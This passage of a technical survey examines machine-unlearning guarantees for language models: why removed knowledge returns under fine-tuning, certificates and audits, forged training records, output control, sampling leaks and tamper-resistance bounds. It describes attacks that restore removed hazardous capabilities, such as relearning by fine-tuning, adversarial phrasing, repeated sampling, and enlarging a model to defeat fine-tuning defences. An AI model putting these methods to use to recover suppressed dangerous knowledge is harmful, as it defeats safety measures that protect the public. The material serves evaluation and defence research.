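The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), adding SAM to RMU and another method changed accuracy after relearning by only about one percentage point. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) added SAM and two other defences to an existing method for a different kind of model, and none reduced relearning by more than 11%. However, using a variant of SAM as the main unlearning method reduced relearning by 40% compared with plain unlearning. Sharpness may contribute, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

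The third explanation is that the removed items and the new training data depend on the same parts of the model. Fazel and colleagues studied this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each person, place or thing and use those numbers to predict whether a statement about them is true. To make the model forget where someone was born, an unlearning method changes the numbers for that person and place, which also damages other facts about them. Later training repairs those other facts by moving the numbers back, and this also restores the forgotten fact.

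They traced most of the recovery to these shared numbers, then designed a method that predicts the later repair and makes its changes where the repair will have least effect. The method reduced relearning by between 46% and 82% compared with the better of two existing methods. This supports the explanation fairly directly for this kind of model, where each fact depends on only a few lists of numbers, but knowledge in a language model is much more entangled.

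In language models, the shared part can be the form of a sentence. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning TOFU's name questions suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the names themselves. Training on other authors' names restored the phrases, and the forgotten names then returned too. When the researchers rephrased the forget set's questions in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to prevent any recovery in the same test. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors. Changing the phrasing changed the outcome, which is stronger evidence that phrasing affects recovery than a correlation would be.

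Xiao and colleagues offer a more general version. A few patterns, which they call dominant components, account for most of the variation in a model's internal signals, and many different texts use them. Most unlearning methods mainly change these components. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change to component k that relearning reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

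where σₖ² is the component's variance, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 95% of the change to one component. For another with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 3%. Their measurements show the same pattern, with relearning often reversing more than 90% of the change to dominant components. The success of CIR and MCU, which avoid these components, also supports it.

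These explanations are compatible. An unlearning method that adjusts only widely shared patterns will leave most of the specific knowledge in place, and almost any later training will undo that adjustment.

### Recovered knowledge or new learning?

To tell recovery from new learning, researchers would ideally give a retrained model exactly the same fine-tuning. They can't simply assume that it will learn nothing. In a knowledge graph, facts help to predict one another, so a model retrained without some of them can partly infer them from the rest. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's improvement:

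leakage = (U₁ − U₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

One test compared an unlearned model's scores on the forgotten facts with a retrained model's, before and after further training. Before the further training, an existing method looked almost as good as retraining. Afterwards, its leakage was 76% of the difference between the original and retrained models' scores.

Leakage can be misleading when the two models start at different levels. If an unlearned model rises from 2% to 10% while a retrained model rises from 8% to 10%, the leakage is six points, even though both end at the same score. The unlearned model may have forgotten too much at first and then recovered to the retrained model's level. A certificate limits the gap between the two models both before and after fine-tuning, so an auditor should compare their scores at both stages as well as their gains.

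Relearning a capability more slowly than a network trained from scratch doesn't prove that the capability was removed. In the artificial-grammar experiments, fine-tuned networks relearned the lowest level of rules more slowly than a network with random weights learned them, even while they still had internal representations of the rules. They were slower because they first had to undo the suppression.

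When retraining is too expensive, Deeb and Roger's independent facts are the best substitute, because the facts used for training reveal little about those used for testing. The original model should get the same fine-tuning, since practice with the question format can raise its score too. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* uses a weaker approach, fine-tuning on related paragraphs that leave out the direct answers. The model might still infer an answer from those paragraphs, so recovery in this test isn't conclusive without a comparison to a model that never knew the material.

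The choice of settings can also exaggerate recovery. Deeb and Roger report the best result across several learning rates and stopping points, selected using the same facts they use to measure recovery. This may partly explain why a model with no knowledge of the birthdays scored 31.2%, when guessing would give about 25%. Fazel and colleagues avoid this by using one half of the test facts to choose the most damaging of 48 training set-ups and reporting results on the other half. Any control model should get as thorough a search as the unlearned one.

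None of the substitutes works well for skills. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent facts, so measuring how much of it an unlearned model has kept still requires models that were never trained on the relevant data.

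## What the certificate takes for granted: training history, repeated requests and an honest developer

A certificate compares the results of two procedures, unlearning and retraining, so the developer has to describe both correctly. The retraining procedure is hard to specify when the original training had several stages. A proof about one fixed request and one model may not apply if people choose what to delete after seeing the model, or if the developer releases several versions. No one can tell from the weights alone whether the developer ran the certified procedure.

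### Models trained in stages

Developers usually train a language model on general text and then on instructions, specialist subjects and refusals of harmful requests. The order of these stages affects the result. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether an unlearning method that ignores the order can reproduce a retrained model. They studied methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO. Their standard, retrain equivalence, requires the unlearned model's predictions on test data to be close on average to a retrained model's.

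They proved that this is impossible in a simple case, linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Each training stage fits a new dataset while keeping the weights near their previous values. It minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + c‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the correct answers and θ the weights, and c sets how strongly the old weights θ_prev hold the new ones back. A model trained on dataset A and then B will almost certainly end with different weights from one trained on B and then A. Call the difference Δ₀.

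Now apply gradient ascent to both models, using the same forget set of k examples with inputs X_U and the same step size η. The correct answers affect both updates equally, so they cancel when we subtract one model from the other. After t steps the difference is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)·X_UᵀX_U)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The other term stretches the difference in every direction that the forget set's inputs cover, and each step stretches it again. The squared distance between the two models' predictions therefore grows in the long run at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is an average stretching rate. With ρ = 0.05, 100 steps multiply this lower limit by about 17,000. Sooner or later, the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

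Much of this growth comes from gradient ascent itself. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient ascent moves a model away from any fixed target exponentially fast, so even a model with a known training history would end up far from the retrained model if the developer didn't stop early. In practice developers do stop early, and we can conclude little about short runs from the theorem.

The experiments cover short runs. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, the invented authors from TOFU, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. The first three datasets always came in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. The researchers then used gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified version of NPO to unlearn the refusals in one pass through the data.

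The side effects depended heavily on the order of training. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied between orders by 12 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Llama 2 13B and 28 for Qwen2.5-14B. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were slowest to remove when the model had learned them last.

Training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a separate test, the researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe questions, along with a refusal, and then made it unlearn one of the wordings. In four of the six possible orders, only the unlearned wording became much less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned that wording first, both became much less likely. A developer who tested only the unlearned wording would have seen success in all six.

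The mathematics figures are changes in accuracy, so they don't show directly how far apart the models ended up. Two of the Llama models provide better evidence, because versions with almost identical predictions before unlearning diverged within a few steps. The researchers ran most combinations only once because of the cost. When they repeated the test four times on the smallest Qwen model, the runs for each order stayed close together at first and then spread out.

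Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified procedures. Their result therefore doesn't show that a certificate is impossible for a model trained in stages. For instance, the main proof for noisy fine-tuning holds for any starting model, so the order of the earlier stages can't invalidate it.

### Which retraining run?

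The order still matters to a certificate because it helps define the reference model. Retraining on A and then B gives a different range of models from retraining on B and then A, so "a model retrained on the retain set" doesn't identify a single p. The experiments with refusals avoid this problem because deleting the refusals always leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions have the same reference. Yu and colleagues did not train that reference, so they can't say which version came closest to it.

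Suppose a developer removes virology papers from a model's fine-tuning data and certifies the result against a reference model made by repeating only the fine-tuning. Both models start from the same base model, which may have been trained on thousands of virology papers, so the reference might pass a hazard test 90% of the time. If the developer instead repeated every training stage without the virology papers, the reference might pass only 2% of the time. Both certificates could be described as covering the same deletion with ε = 0.1, but the first guarantees that the unlearned model passes at least 88.9% of the time, and the second guarantees that it passes at most 2.2% of the time.

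For hazardous capability, the most useful reference repeats every training stage in the original order, with the forget set removed from each. It should also recreate any training material that an earlier version of the model produced, such as the answers that human raters compared, because that material may contain some of the removed knowledge. The looser definition by Koloskova and colleagues requires only that some suitable reference algorithm exists. That is enough for a proof about deletion, but a developer can't measure p without specifying the algorithm.

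### Requests that depend on the model

Most certificates assume that whoever chooses the forget set hasn't looked at the model. But people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. Chourasia and Shah use a small example to show how such requests can leak information even when the developer retrains perfectly.

In their example, each record is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the "model" is the sum of the records in the database. The database contains −2, 2 and a third number, which is either −1 or 1. The developer publishes the sum. If it is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

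If the third number is −1, the first sum is −1, the people with negative numbers leave, and the new sum is 2. If it is 1, the first sum is 1, the people with positive numbers leave, and the new sum is −2. An observer who sees only the new sum, but knows how people react, can work out which number the developer deleted, even though the new sum is exactly what retraining would give. The information leaks because the first sum influenced who stayed.

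Chourasia and Shah build a similar case in which ε and δ are zero even under a definition that allows requests to depend on earlier models. By the tenth request, an observer can identify a deleted record with at least 99.2% probability.

Gupta and colleagues had already addressed a related problem, in which requests depend on the random choices made during training. A developer might assign documents at random to 20 shards and train a model on each. Someone who can tell from the published predictions which documents are in shard 7 could ask the developer to delete all of them. This would leave one empty shard and 19 full ones, which randomly reassigning the remaining documents would almost never produce.

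Their remedy is to apply differential privacy to those random choices. This extends a guarantee for requests fixed in advance to requests that depend on earlier models, but with a larger ε. When the privacy method's own δ is small enough to ignore, ε increases by roughly the number of random choices times the square of the method's privacy parameter. With a million choices, that parameter would have to be about 0.001 to keep the increase near 1, ignoring constants. In their experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to defeat the attacks they tried.

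The example with the sums involves no random choices, so protecting them can't help there. Chourasia and Shah therefore also apply differential privacy to the remaining records, which limits how much any record can influence later requests. Using a related measure of closeness, they prove that each earlier release the requester has seen adds the same amount to the bound. If the guarantee for fixed requests is 0.1 and the privacy parameter is 0.5, five earlier releases raise the bound to 2.6. They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. In a language model, this would seriously reduce general knowledge, judging by how much VaultGemma lost.

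This kind of leak matters less for hazardous knowledge than for privacy, because a pattern of deletions might reveal that a particular paper was once in the data but would rarely reveal its contents.

A safety team's own choices are a bigger concern. The team may test a model and put only the documents that cover what it answered correctly in the forget set. A model retrained on the remaining documents could learn something the first model happened to miss. The developer therefore has to measure p on models retrained without the final forget set, and can't infer it from questions the original model failed to answer.

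Handling requests can also take more computation than the developer expects. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) point out in *Hard to Forget* that certificates put no practical limit on this computation, and that strategically chosen training data can force full retraining.

### Certifying a whole sequence of releases

A certificate for each released model doesn't guarantee much about a long series of releases. Chourasia and Shah prove that, for any ε above zero, some method meets the standard definition at every release and still eventually reveals a deleted record. This is possible because the definition lets the developer keep a secret internal version of the model.

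For example, suppose the internal version retains one yes-or-no fact about a deleted document, and each release includes a biased coin flip that gives the right answer 54% of the time. If the reference uses a fair coin, every release satisfies ε = 0.1, but a majority vote over 1,000 independent releases would give the right answer more than 99% of the time.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, instead certify the whole sequence of releases, even when each request depends on earlier ones. Their measure of closeness, μ, is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Telling the unlearned sequence from the retrained one must be at least as hard as telling which curve a single draw came from. If the two sequences are equally likely beforehand, the best test is right at most 69% of the time at μ = 1 and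 98% at μ = 4.

If a developer certifies each of 16 releases separately at μ = 1, the guarantee for all of them together is μ = √16 = 4. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time when given the whole sequence of reference models. With the unlearned models instead, the same attacker could succeed up to about 15% of the time at μ = 1 and up to 97% at μ = 4, so the combined guarantee barely limits the attacker.

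Their method updates the model after each request with one Newton step from the original weights, then adds noise. If the noise is fresh each time, an observer who collects the releases can average some of it away, so each release needs more noise. For a large number M of deletions, the noise variance has to be about M/5 times what a single release after all M deletions would need. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old noise and adding a little more at each release. The new noise then only has to hide the change in the method's error since the previous release, and the total variance is about the same as for a single release.

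In a test on 24,000 credit records with 16 deletions, accumulating the noise kept the models closer to the retrained ones than adding fresh noise did. But the model had only six weights. The proofs require a smooth convex loss and a number of weights that stays fixed as the data grows, so they don't cover language models.

When the noise accumulates, both the unlearned and the retrained sequences start from the original model, which was fitted to all the data without adding noise. The certificate doesn't limit what someone could learn from that original model.

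### When the original weights are already public

Chourasia and Shah exclude attacks that compare a model before and after a deletion, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. That exclusion is reasonable for a privacy request, because the person still benefits when the company stops using their data. But when the aim is to remove a hazardous capability, an earlier public copy of the model defeats the purpose.

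To apply the certificate to an attacker who has the original weights, we must also give those weights to the attacker who faces the reference model. If the original model passes a hazard test 95% of the time, then p is at least 0.95, since the attacker can ignore the reference model and use the original. An attacker can ignore the unlearned model in the same way, so the certificate can be valid with ε = δ = 0 and have no safety value.

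Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a new, much more capable model may not stop people from using the model to apply that knowledge. As Shumailov and colleagues argued, a model can use information that someone supplies in the prompt, and the old copy may be able to supply it. The developer therefore has to remove the knowledge before the first public release of the weights. A company that only hosts its model has more time, because it can withdraw the old version as long as nobody has copied the weights.

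### Forged training records

A developer might claim to have retrained a model without certain documents and offer the training record as evidence. Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. For instance, gradients of 3 and 5 average to 4, as do gradients of 2 and 6.

A dishonest developer can alter the training record by replacing every batch that contained a forgotten document with another batch that gives almost the same update. The record then describes a training run that never used the document but ended with practically the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging and report that it works on standard models and datasets.

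Even a detailed training record can be forged. A checker could ask for saved copies of the model, along with the data and settings for every step, and recompute the steps. But different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to accept small discrepancies, and a forged batch only has to stay within that tolerance. Forging would probably be much harder if the developer had to commit to the order of the data before training.

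Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm, and that a developer can at most demonstrate that it ran a particular algorithm. They suggest doing this with verifiable computation, a set of techniques for proving that a computer ran a given program correctly.

They also argue that forging invalidates the usual definition of approximate unlearning, because a developer could "unlearn" without changing the model. This is true of any definition that requires only that training without the data could have produced these weights. A certificate, however, concerns how often each kind of model appears. A forged record describes a run that is possible but that random selection of batches would almost never produce. If retrained models pass a hazard test 2% of the time and the original nearly always passes, then leaving the original unchanged violates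 the certificate's definition for any small ε, however good the forged record is.

Alkhatib and colleagues cite forging as a reason to give up indistinguishability as a goal. They acknowledge that a trusted third party could authenticate the record but think this would add complications. Forging makes the record poor evidence, but it doesn't reduce the protection when the developer has really run the procedure. A large fraud about hazardous knowledge may be easier to catch than one about a single person's data, since an outsider can test the released model. If the model passes nearly every time and there is good evidence that p is small, the developer's claim is probably false.

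An honest developer can also invalidate a certificate by accident. Noisy methods give a different result each time, so a developer might run the unlearning step 50 times and release the most accurate model. That choice depends on all 50 models, so under the general rule their ε values add up. If each run has ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the released model is only ε = 5. An auditor could catch this by repeating the unlearning with the recorded noise and checking how many runs there were. The auditor would have to keep the noise secret, because the guarantee doesn't hold against anyone who knows it.

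### Auditing ε

Auditors can also test whether an algorithm satisfies its claimed ε. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor can run the training and unlearning algorithms as often as they like and knows the initial weights and the order of the data, but not the noise or other random choices.

The auditor divides some data into batches and chooses half of them at random. The training algorithm trains a model on the chosen batches and the retain set, and the unlearning algorithm then removes the chosen batches. The auditor looks at the resulting model and guesses which batches were chosen. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be no better than chance.

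Guesses that do better put a lower limit on ε. When δ = 0, every unlearned model is within ε of the same reference, so any two unlearned models are within 2ε of each other. With N equally likely selections of batches, the chance of guessing the whole selection correctly is therefore at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1)

Six batches can be split in half in 20 ways, so a blind guess is right 5% of the time. At ε = 1, an auditor can be right at most 28% of the time. An auditor who was right 60% of the time over a very large number of runs could conclude that ε is at least 1.67. With fewer runs, the auditor has to allow for luck, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues report limits that hold with 95% confidence.

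They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and a small text model on the works of Shakespeare. These are the main results, with the forgotten photographs chosen at random:

| Method | Guarantee | Lower limit on ε, CIFAR-100 | Lower limit on ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning with model clipping | certified | about 0 | not tested |
| Newton-style update with noise | certified only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.18 |
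| Fine-tuning on the retain set | none | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | none | 79.5 | 0.17 |

The second row is the most useful result. The proof for that method assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and the audit showed the problem. A developer who cited the certificate without checking its assumptions would have been badly wrong.

The result for noisy fine-tuning is much weaker evidence than it looks. The lower limit stayed near zero even when the researchers set the target ε to 100,000, so the audit gives about the same result for a strong guarantee as for an empty one. The test used six batches and 100 runs. Even if the auditor had guessed every selection correctly, the formula would have given a lower limit of only about 3.2. In the other CIFAR-100 results, the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run, each about a single photograph, which allows much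 higher limits. The gap between 0 and 142.5 therefore partly reflects the design of the tests. Two of the three researchers who ran the audit, Koloskova and Koyejo, also helped to design noisy fine-tuning.

Audits can be more sensitive on simple problems. In one test with a convex loss and 200,000 trials, an audit of a method with a target ε of 1 gave a lower limit of 0.39 on ε.

The main audit also assumes that δ is exactly zero. Methods that add Gaussian noise usually need a small positive δ, so a positive lower limit on ε doesn't strictly disprove their certificates. Lower limits as high as 142.5 would probably hold up if the audit allowed for a positive δ, because the guesses must have been far better than chance.

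Even a very sensitive audit wouldn't show whether the developer was honest, because it tests the algorithm the developer handed over, and the developer might have used a different one to produce the released model.

### Membership tests and missing capabilities

The audit is a form of membership inference. A failed membership test is no evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, though developers often report one as evidence that unlearning worked.

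Triantafillou and colleagues pointed out that the model may have learned the same subject from other documents. If a developer retrains a model without 100 virology papers, a membership test on those papers should do no better than chance, but the model might still pass a hazard test 90% of the time because it learned from thousands of other papers.

When a membership test fails to detect a difference, that doesn't even show that the unlearned model resembles a retrained one. Many of these tests rely on a model's confidence on an example, so a method can defeat them by suppressing that confidence while leaving the knowledge in the weights. SCRUB passed such a test in experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, yet its knowledge of the forgotten photographs soon came back. Gradient ascent has no guarantee, yet its lower limit in one audit was only 0.17 on Shakespeare, compared with 79.5 on CIFAR-100.

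The bound on capability, q ≤ e^ε · p + δ, requires an upper limit on ε, but a membership test can provide only a lower limit. A lower limit of 0, for example, holds for every unlearning method, including one that does nothing. The test also provides no information about p.

A successful membership test is also weak evidence of danger. It might succeed because the model remembers a document's formatting or an unusual phrase, but nothing useful. To find out whether the capability is absent, the developer has to test for it directly, before and after fine-tuning.

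## Guarantees aimed at outputs or at relearning itself

A developer can try to prove something about the capability directly, without comparing the model to a retrained one. Statistical tests can already put an upper bound on how often a fixed model of any size answers hazardous questions. But the bound covers only questions like those in the test, and it no longer holds once someone changes the weights. Attempts to prove that relearning will be slow have so far produced bounds too loose to use, or defences that a knowledgeable attacker can undo.

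### Output control

Alkhatib and colleagues want proofs about what a deployed model produces, which they call output control. A grading function g scores each output against the correct answer Y, and an output is admissible if its score reaches a threshold λ:

a = 1 if g(θ(X), Y) ≥ λ, and a = 0 otherwise

Here θ(X) is the unlearned model's output for the input X. An unlearning method achieves (α, β)-output control, with α no larger than β, if

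Pr[a = 1] ≥ 1 − α on inputs the model should still handle, and

Pr[a = 0] ≥ β on inputs it should have forgotten

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.99, the model must give admissible answers to at least 92% of ordinary questions and at most 1% of hazardous ones. Neither condition involves a retrained model, so the developer doesn't need to know p.

The grade must be a measure that should be high on ordinary questions and low on hazardous ones, such as correctness. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest grading how toxic or harmful an output is, but then one of the two conditions would require harmful outputs, whichever way the scale runs. Correctness can also cause a problem if the questions are multiple-choice. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, so a β well above 0.75 would force a model to avoid the right answers, which it can only do if it has some information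 about them.

The definition allows any method of achieving these rates, including changing the weights or adding a filter that blocks certain answers. A model with all its hazardous knowledge intact can therefore satisfy the definition as long as the filter stays on.

### A worked calibration

Suppose a developer fixes the grading rule, draws 300 questions at random from a large pool of hazardous questions that need written answers, and finds that the unlearned model gets none right. If the model could answer 1% of the pool, it would get all 300 wrong only 4.9% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, which gives β = 0.99. Three correct answers would raise the limit to about 2.6%. For ordinary questions, 940 admissible answers out of 1,000 would support α = 0.08 at the same confidence.

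Developers usually try several versions and keep the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. Alkhatib and colleagues use a framework called learn-then-test, which treats each version as a separate hypothesis and requires stronger evidence as the number of versions grows. With 20 versions, the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by 20. The developer would then need about 600 questions without a correct answer, twice as many as before.

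They also use calibration to set the threshold λ. This is risky for written answers because raising the threshold may only relabel the same text as inadmissible.

In conformal prediction, which they treat as a special case, moving the threshold does change the output. The classifier gives a list of candidate categories, and the threshold determines its length. To set the threshold, the developer takes n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on and scores each as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the right category. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, that is the 950th smallest. If that score is 0.98, the classifier lists every category to which it gives a probability of at least 2%.

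A new example of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so its correct category will be on the list at least 95% of the time. Conformal unlearning keeps this guarantee for retained data and also requires lists for forgotten examples to omit the correct category with probability at least β.

Leaving the correct category out of the list too reliably reveals what it is. If there were four categories and the list for a forgotten photograph always contained the three wrong ones, anyone could work out the fourth. Alkhatib and colleagues recognise a related problem with models that return the same fixed output for every forgotten input, which makes those inputs easy to identify.

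### Users who choose their own questions

All these calculations assume that the questions people ask resemble the calibration questions, but a determined user can ask different ones. Suppose one odd phrasing always gets a correct answer and accounts for 0.5% of the pool. The 1% guarantee still holds, yet anyone who knows the phrasing succeeds every time. An unlearning certificate does cover this user, because searching for the best prompt is post-processing, but it guarantees only that the search will work about as often as on a reference model.

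The guarantee also does not cover a fine-tuned copy, which is a different model from the one the developer tested. The developer could fine-tune many copies with a fixed recipe and test those, but the result would hold only for that recipe.

Alkhatib and colleagues call the mismatch between calibration and use a substantive but manageable limitation, and point to versions of conformal prediction that tolerate some change in the data. These help when the change is limited or the developer can estimate it, but someone searching for the worst possible prompt can move as far from the calibration set as they like.

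Another objection is that data-protection law concerns the use of personal data, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy it. They answer that unlearning has purposes beyond legal compliance, and that research on the weights should continue alongside output control. They consider both necessary, and rely on the research on weights to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. Their proposal was therefore not meant to protect a downloaded model by itself.

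They also respond to the complaint that someone has to pick a grading function in advance, whereas indistinguishability seems to cover every harm at once. They think this apparent generality only hides which threat matters. This is only half right, because a certificate does cover every test at once, but it gives no useful information about hazardous capability until someone has picked a test and estimated p for it.

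An outsider with suitable questions can check a claim of output control without retraining anything or trusting the developer's account of the training, which is one clear advantage over a certificate.

### Asking the same question many times

Chatbots normally pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can produce many answers. Most unlearning tests check only the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable word. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that methods which passed such tests leaked the removed information under ordinary sampling.

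One proposed method samples n answers to a prompt, counts the leaks, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. If 1,000 answers contain no leak, that probability is at most 0.46%, with 99% confidence. When leakage is a matter of degree, the method uses a more general bound that adds a fixed margin to the observed frequency. For 1,000 answers at the same confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so the limit can't be lower than 4.8% even if no answer leaks.

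At a leak rate of 0.46% per answer, a user who asks for another 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of getting at least one leak. More generally, a test that finds no leak in n answers cannot rule out, at 99% confidence, a 99% chance of a leak in the next n.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier work for looking at one answer at a time. They measure the expected score of the most revealing of k answers, which rose sharply with k for nearly all existing methods on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE-News, a benchmark for unlearning news articles. Their own method repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set. On TOFU, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 samples, but this is an estimate without the confidence limit that Scholten and colleagues provide.

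One of their examples shows that a reference model is still useful for interpreting such results. The question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the article gave the right answer, 669, in the most revealing of its 64 samples. It must have guessed the number or picked it up elsewhere, so a correct answer among many samples doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

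### A bound on relearning

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, try to limit what fine-tuning can bring back. They work with the margin, which compares the right token in a removed answer with its strongest rival:

m = ln(probability of the right token) − ln(probability of the most probable wrong token)

If the right token has a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong token has 40%, the margin is −3.0. A positive margin means the right token is the most likely one. Yin and colleagues measure the margin at the point in each answer where the model is least certain, and average it over the forget set. The gap, Δ, is the unlearned model's average minus the retrained model's.

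They tested 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3 models of three sizes, using TOFU. The gap was positive in 41 of the 42 combinations, meaning that the unlearned model's margin was still above the retrained model's. This is partly because many unlearning losses, including NPO's, stop lowering a token's probability once it is low, while training on the retained text keeps that probability up. Their remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a loss term that keeps lowering the margin as long as it is above the retrained model's, and a second term that limits changes to the model's behaviour on unrelated instructions.

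They then prove a limit on the gap after N steps of fine-tuning:

Δ(after) ≤ Δ(before) + NηHG + ½NL(ηH)² + c

The lift budget is everything added to Δ(before). The step size η and the update limit H matter only through their product, ηH, which is the furthest the weights can move in one step. G is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in the region of weights the attacker may explore. L, the smoothness constant, limits how fast that slope can change. The last term, c, is a technical allowance of less than 0.1.

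A step of length ηH, taken in the steepest direction, raises the margin by at most ηHG, plus ½L(ηH)² because the slope may increase along the way. Adding this bound over N steps gives the budget, which holds for any training data and any algorithm that respects the limits. If the gap starts below zero by more than the budget, no attacker within those limits can raise the margin back to the retrained model's level.

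### How loose the bound is

Yin and colleagues measured these quantities during 20-step attacks on three models with 1 billion weights each. Each model had been treated with one of the older methods and then with Margin Calibration. For the model first unlearned with NPO, the steps covered a total distance of 4.47 and the steepest slope was 61.0, so the slope term is about 273. The curvature term adds about 62, for a total of 335. The measured rise in the margin was 7.2.

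| Method used before Margin Calibration | Gap before the attack | Lift budget | Measured lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus training on the retain set) | −91 | 12,641 | 102.0 |
| NPO | −4.0 | 335 | 7.2 |
| UNDIAL (imitation of an altered copy of the model) | +1.8 | 53 | 1.0 |

They acknowledge that the bound is loose by one to two orders of magnitude and doesn't certify any of these models. Even a perfectly tight bound might not help. In the first two rows, the measured lift is larger than the model's initial gap below zero, which suggests that 20 steps were enough to bring the margin back above the retrained model's level. The comparison is rough because the lifts come from 40 examples and the gaps from a larger sample.

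The budgets in the table are also too small to serve as proofs, because they use the steepest slopes encountered in these attacks, while the theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in the permitted region.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned the model on 20 forgotten examples, and the researchers scored its answers on the other forgotten examples by word overlap with the correct text. Margin Calibration lowered the average score across the 14 methods from 0.41 to 0.18 at the smallest model size. It lowered the score in all 97 comparisons, including those with 8-billion-weight models. When the attacker used 100 examples, no score at the smallest size exceeded 0.33. An attack aimed directly at the margin did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

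The methods badly damaged nearby knowledge. In the smallest models, a combined score for knowledge they should have kept fell from 0.27 to 0.11. General knowledge declined less, and at the two larger sizes, MMLU scores stayed within 0.03 of the originals for 11 of the 14 methods.

Margin Calibration also pushed most models far past the retrained one, with an average gap of −30.8 at the smallest size. A tight certificate would rule out such overshooting if it happened reliably. Overshooting can also expose the forget set. In membership tests, the forgotten examples were often unusually unfamiliar to the model, and an attacker can use that just as well as unusual familiarity.

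### Proofs that fine-tuning will be slow

Developers' own tests of resistance to fine-tuning have been unreliable, which makes a proof attractive. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside teams estimate that the best defences resist several hundred.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rewrite a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but the curvature of its loss becomes extreme. Large steps then make training unstable, and steps small enough to be stable are too small to have any effect.

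They compared this with ten earlier defences, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning each model to try to raise its WMDP biology score above 60%. All ten earlier defences failed. At the fastest setting, most lasted fewer than 70 steps, and the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted about 126. The rewritten model broke down at every setting they tried instead of learning the material. Before the attack, its scores on general tests were within about a point of the original model's. The same rewriting, at the same strength, also worked on a model with 20 billion weights.

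The theory behind this is weaker than the experiments. The formulas relating curvature to training time give an upper bound on the number of steps needed. Raising that bound means training is no longer guaranteed to be fast, but it doesn't prove that a particular attack will be slow.

The same paper also proves that an expert who understands the rewriting can defeat the defence by making the model larger, which restores fast training. The extra size needed grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. Under the theorem's assumptions, this result applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. The paper therefore distinguishes accidental misuse, which such a defence could reduce, from deliberate attack.

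Equivalent rewriting is also a problem for the lift budget. It can move the weights far in one operation, so an attacker who starts with it exceeds the step-length limit, and the bound of Yin and colleagues no longer applies.

### Why missing information isn't enough

Relearning might seem certain to be slow if the weights contain no information about the forgotten data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto's work on readout functions bounds that information by the average divergence between the unlearned model and one that never trained on the data, so the bound shrinks to zero as the two models' distributions become identical.

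Rosati and colleagues showed in their paper on filtered models that a model with no information about the right answers can still learn them in one step. They define a tamper-resistance certificate as a lower limit on the number of steps that the fastest attack in a stated family needs. Equivalent versions of a model contain the same information but can learn at different speeds. A certificate based on information alone has to give every version the same limit, so that limit can't exceed the number of steps that the fastest-learning version needs.

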